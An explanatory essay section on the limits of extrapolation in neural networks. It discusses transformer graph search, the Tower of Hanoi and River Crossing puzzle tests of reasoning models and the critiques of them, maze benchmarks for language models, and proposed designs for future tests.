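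Therefore, if larger mazes are added to the training set to rule out a heuristic but have paths longer than the network can trace, they may teach it a new heuristic instead.

The first and third rows of the table are not enough on their own, because a network can also learn a procedure with a limited range. The Neural GPUs, for example, lost carries beyond a predictable distance even though they ran for enough steps to carry further.

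### Search by merging reachable sets

A transformer trained to search graphs has a learned limit of the same kind. Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, gave small transformers a start, a goal and a list of the one-way edges in a graph without cycles. The transformer had to name the next node on a path from the start to the goal. The same task can represent a simple logical proof, with each edge standing for a rule such as "if Alice is a mammal, then Alice has fur".

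The researchers measure difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps a solver has to explore before it can tell which way to go. Suppose one route reaches the goal after five steps and the only other route reaches a dead end after three. The lookahead is three, because the solver can rule out the wrong route by following it to its end.

Random graphs mostly have a lookahead of one or two, so a network trained on them rarely needs to explore further. Saparov and colleagues therefore built a balanced training set in which all lookaheads were equally common and simple shortcuts did not work. They trained six-layer networks on 883 million examples, with graphs of up to 41 nodes and lookaheads of up to 20. The network trained on random graphs did poorly even at a lookahead of five, but the one trained on the balanced set was nearly perfect on new graphs of every type tested.

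To find out how the networks solved the task, the researchers changed one attention weight at a time and recorded which changes affected the answer. From this, they reconstructed how information moved through the network on 2,000 graphs, and they found the same procedure for almost all of them. For each node, the network stores a set of nodes reachable from it. Each layer expands all these sets at once by merging each one with the set of a node at its edge. The method did not find this procedure in an untrained network.

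The number of layers limits how far this procedure can reach. If every node starts with a set containing only itself, and each layer joins two equally long stretches of a path, the combined stretch contains 2 nodes after one layer, 4 after two and 2^L after L. The farthest node is then 2^L − 1 steps away. The table compares this with passing information one step per layer and with the tripling that Ye and colleagues describe, though their networks receive the edges in a more convenient form.

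| Layers | One step per layer | Doubling | Tripling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 27 |
| 6 | 6 | 63 | 729 |
| 8 | 8 | 255 | 6,561 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,023 | 59,049 |

The longest possible path in a 59×59 maze has 899 steps. Tracing it would take 899 layers at one step per layer, 10 if the traced length doubles with each layer, and 7 if it triples. These are upper limits, and a real network may need some layers to read the edges and deliver the answer.

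When Saparov and colleagues trained a six-layer network only on lookaheads of up to 12, it also solved graphs with lookaheads of 13 and 14, but none beyond that. Depth cannot explain this limit, since the same architecture handled lookaheads of 20 when its training included them. In the reconstructions, many merges did not join the largest sets available, which suggests that the network was not using each layer fully. It had more than enough layers to cover 12 steps, and its training never required it to go further. The merging procedure works at any distance, but this network had learned to carry it out over only about the distances it needed.

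### Larger graphs and larger networks

Saparov and colleagues found it harder to train the networks as the graphs grew. They trained eight-layer networks with 14 random seeds for each graph size and counted how many reached 99.5% accuracy on the training task. The share fell towards zero for the largest graphs. Eight layers can in principle merge sets over 255 steps, far more than these graphs require, so the networks had enough capacity, but training did not find the solution. As with parity, a failure to learn the training task is not evidence about extrapolation.

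Making the networks larger did not reliably help. On graphs with 31 nodes, a network's size had no clear relation to the amount of training it needed. Writing out intermediate steps made the task easier. Networks with three layers learned to continue a depth-first search, one node at a time, at every graph size tested, but they still had more difficulty as the graphs grew. Larger networks learned this from fewer examples but needed more computation in total.

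The researchers conclude that standard training is unlikely to teach future transformers to search robustly. That is a broad conclusion to draw from networks whose internal states were often only 16 numbers wide. They acknowledge that much larger models might behave differently, and that training on easy graphs first or using recurrent transformers might help.

Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, found that the benefit of scale depends on the graph. They trained each network on pairs of node names from one fixed graph, labelled by whether a path leads from the first node to the second, and tested it on other pairs. The graph itself was not part of the input. Larger networks did better on grids whose edges all point in fixed directions, but there was no comparable improvement on graphs made of separate chains. In these grids, a path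 exists exactly when none of the second node's coordinates is smaller than the corresponding coordinate of the first. The network therefore only has to learn coordinates and compare them, so the gain on grids is not evidence that larger networks learn to search.

*The Depth Ceiling* (2026) proposes star graphs as a cleaner way to measure how far language models can plan without writing anything down. A star has a source in the middle and k branches with m nodes each. The branches look alike at the source, so a model that cannot trace a whole branch can only guess, with probability 1/k of being right. An experimenter can increase m until accuracy falls to 1/k, and the value of m at which this happens is a direct estimate of the planning depth.

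### Puzzles for models with unknown training data

Pretrained language models pose a further problem because outsiders do not know which instances were in their training data. A model may solve a large puzzle because it saw the answer on a web page during training, or fail a small one because the format is unfamiliar. Experimenters can generate new instances, but they cannot be sure these are larger or harder than the ones in training.

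*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known size test of such models. It mainly tested reasoning models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which write a long chain of intermediate text before answering. It also compared the first two with versions that answer more directly. Each model had to list all the moves of a solution, and a program checked them one by one. Most models had a limit of 64,000 tokens, and every model had 25 attempts per puzzle size.

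In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, the player swaps two rows of checkers by sliding and jumping. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player restacks blocks in a given order. The table gives the approximate puzzle size at which accuracy broke down, which varied between models.

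| Puzzle | Fewest moves at size N | Size at which models broke down |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 2^N − 1 | 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | (N + 1)² − 1 | 4 checkers per colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | 11 for three pairs | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | Roughly proportional to N | About 30 blocks for DeepSeek-R1 |

On the easiest puzzles, the direct versions did at least as well as the reasoning models. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on the hardest. Near the difficulty at which they failed, the reasoning models began to write less intermediate text, although most had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the models lack problem-solving abilities that generalize to more complex puzzles.

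The number of moves a puzzle requires does not explain how hard it is for the models. They could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but often failed by the fourth move in River Crossing. The researchers suspect that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. If so, the models did worse on them partly because they were less familiar with them.

### Whether the models ran out of room

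Many critics objected that the models had run out of tokens. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply drafted largely by the language model Claude Opus, estimates that each move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about 10 tokens. The table uses this estimate.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
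| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

A model limited to 64,000 tokens cannot list the solution for 13 or more disks, so failures at those sizes are uninformative. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed all sizes above 12. Even 12 disks may be too many, because the prompt asks for the complete list in both the intermediate text and the answer, which would take about 82,000 tokens.

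But the breakdown came at seven or eight disks, where listing the moves takes only a few thousand tokens. Lawsen concedes this and suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. In one replication, a model stopped with the remark "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Stopping early may explain some incomplete lists, but not illegal moves near the start of a list. With eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255.

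Small errors accumulating at a constant rate don't explain Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures, because its error rate per move must rise with the number of disks. It was nearly perfect with five disks. If that means at least 95% of its attempts were correct, its error rate was at most about 0.17% per move. At that rate, it would solve the eight-disk puzzle about 66% of the time, and only about 15% of its ten-disk attempts would go wrong within the first 100 moves. Its actual accuracy was close to zero from eight disks upwards, and its first error typically came around move 100 with ten disks and before move 50 with 12.

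Shojaee and colleagues also checked whether random sampling of tokens caused the failures. They ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where it always picks the most likely next token. It failed completely at eight disks. With sampling, it had solved 18% of attempts at that size and failed completely at nine.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the length explanation more directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and gave it the resulting position before each new request. No single answer had to be long, but the model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. One wrong answer ended the attempt, so errors could still accumulate, and there were only ten attempts per size. Results got worse when two copies of the model took turns. The copies often made legal moves back and forth without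 getting closer to the goal.

The Tower of Hanoi results thus don't fit an output limit or a constant rate of slips, but more than one explanation is still possible. A model may lack a reliable procedure, or it may have one but track the disks less reliably as their number grows.

### Giving or asking for the algorithm

Shojaee and colleagues put an algorithm for solving the puzzle in the prompt, to test whether the models could carry out a solution they did not have to find. In the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, the models failed at about the same puzzle size as they had without the algorithm. The researchers take this as evidence that the models cannot reliably follow explicit steps.

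The Checker Jumping result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the algorithm in the prompt tries every possible move and backtracks when it gets stuck. A model that followed it would still have to search for the solution. The Tower of Hanoi algorithm gives the solution without search, but the model has to keep track of many nested subproblems. A simpler test would use a rule that determines each move from the current position.

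Lawsen asked for a program, rather than a list of moves, to solve the 15-disk puzzle. Several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, almost always succeeded with fewer than 5,000 tokens, although there were too few trials for firm statistics. Lawsen concludes that the models understand the algorithm and that the original test measured their willingness to write long lists.

Writing a program is a poor test of extrapolation, however, because the same few lines solve the puzzle for 3 disks or 15, so the size in the prompt doesn't affect the difficulty. The recursive solution is also a standard textbook exercise, so a model may recall it. Shojaee and colleagues reject external tools in these tests for a similar reason. The two experiments measure different abilities, and a model's success in writing the program does not show that it can carry out the steps.

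### Impossible and easy river crossings

The original River Crossing test mistakenly included puzzles with no solution and counted every attempt at them as a failure. With a boat for three people, the puzzle cannot be solved for six or more pairs. Lawsen pointed out the mistake, and Shojaee and colleagues now use only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They argue that their conclusion stands because models already failed with three pairs.

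Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the test using only solvable puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, the version on which the earlier models had mostly failed. It also solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It used the most tokens and succeeded least often on the hardest puzzles, which had four or five pairs and a boat for three.

The success with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because a boat for four lets the solver repeat a simple pattern in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back. No pair is split up, so no actor is ever without their own agent. This takes 2 × 100 − 3 = 197 crossings and no search. With five pairs and a boat for three, a solver has to split pairs and check every bank. The smaller puzzle is therefore the better test of planning, since the larger one tests whether the model can repeat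 a simple pattern about a hundred times.

### Mazes for language models

*MazeEval* (Einarsson, 2025) has models move through a maze without seeing it. At each step, a model receives its coordinates, the goal's coordinates, the distance to the nearest wall in each direction, and a record of where it has been, then chooses a direction. Each maze has a single route to the goal. The mazes range from 5×5 to 15×15 cells, with five mazes per size. An attempt ends when the model has visited one cell ten times or made 3n² moves in an n×n maze.

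OpenAI's o3 solved all the mazes up to 15×15 and a 30×30 maze, but failed on a 40×40 one. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were reliable only up to 8×8 or 9×9, although each solved at least one maze of 11×11 or 12×12. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved no maze larger than 8×8.

The limits on moves do not explain these failures, because a rule as simple as wall following would have solved every maze within those limits. A wall follower uses each of the n² − 1 passages at most twice, so it needs fewer than 2n² moves, and it returns to any one cell only a few times. In every failure, the model looped, returning repeatedly to the same cell even though its input listed the cells it had visited.

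Einarsson also ran the same mazes with instructions in Icelandic. The largest maze that Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve shrank from 11×11 or 12×12 to 8×8, while o3 still solved every maze up to 15×15. A maze requires the same moves in either language, so the size at which those three models fail cannot depend only on how long a procedure they can carry out.

Five successes out of five are consistent with a failure rate of up to 45% at any one size. Over all 55 mazes from 5×5 to 15×15, o3's results are consistent with a failure rate of about 5%. There is only one result for each of the two larger sizes, and the failure at 40×40 could have many causes, including the growing record of visited cells.

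*Lost in Aggregation* (Jiang, Luo and Meng, 2026) has better controls. It tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B on 1,050 generated mazes without loops, from 3×3 to 30×30 cells. On small mazes, it compared written descriptions, lists of open cells' coordinates, maps drawn with text characters, and pictures. The coordinate lists worked best, far better than pictures. A failure with pictures alone could therefore have come from the format.

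Even with coordinates, the models solved almost no mazes of 10×10 or larger when they had to give the whole route at once. The token limit increased with maze size so that it never cut off a route. To check whether the models could read the larger mazes, the researchers asked short questions about the same text, such as which cells in a row are open or which way to turn at a junction. The input was equally long in every case, so its length could not explain why the models did better on some questions than others.

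The models still scored between 30% and 75% on questions about single navigation decisions in mazes far larger than those they could solve. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models have the separate skills but cannot combine them over a long route. Accumulated errors may explain much of the gap, since a model that chooses correctly at 75% of junctions gets ten in a row right only about 6% of the time. Some of the scores are also close to the 25% that guessing gives on most of these questions.

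In a further test, a program walked along the corridors and prompted the model for a decision only at junctions. When the program also backed out of dead ends and identified junctions as such in the prompt, GPT-4o's success rate rose by up to 92 percentage points on medium-sized mazes, but its performance broke down again at 30×30. A program that backs out of dead ends already performs much of a depth-first search, so it would be useful to compare these results with those of the same program making random choices at junctions.

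### Testing a current model

All the language models in these experiments were released in 2025 or earlier, so the instance sizes at which they failed are a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026. The experiments are more useful as designs to repeat, with a few changes.

1. Run an ordinary solver on every instance first. This would have caught the impossible river crossings, and it also gives the number of moves needed to estimate the output length.

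2. Vary the starting position. The standard Tower of Hanoi has only one instance per size, so 25 attempts at eight disks are 25 attempts at the same puzzle. Eight disks can stand on three pegs in 3^8 = 6,561 ways, which gives about 43 million combinations of start and goal. Few of these are likely to appear in any training set.

3. Separate the number of disks from the number of moves. If the five largest of ten disks already stand on the target peg and the other five are stacked on another peg, the solution takes only 31 moves. A model that solves the standard five-disk puzzle but fails here has trouble with the number of disks, because the solution is no longer.

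4. Halve the token limit and run the test again. If output length causes the break, a model that could just list the moves for 12 disks will now manage only 11. A break at eight disks should stay where it is.

5. Record the position of the first error in every attempt. Correct moves up to the point where the output ends suggest a limit on length. Errors that come earlier as the puzzle grows suggest that the model executes each step less reliably on larger instances.
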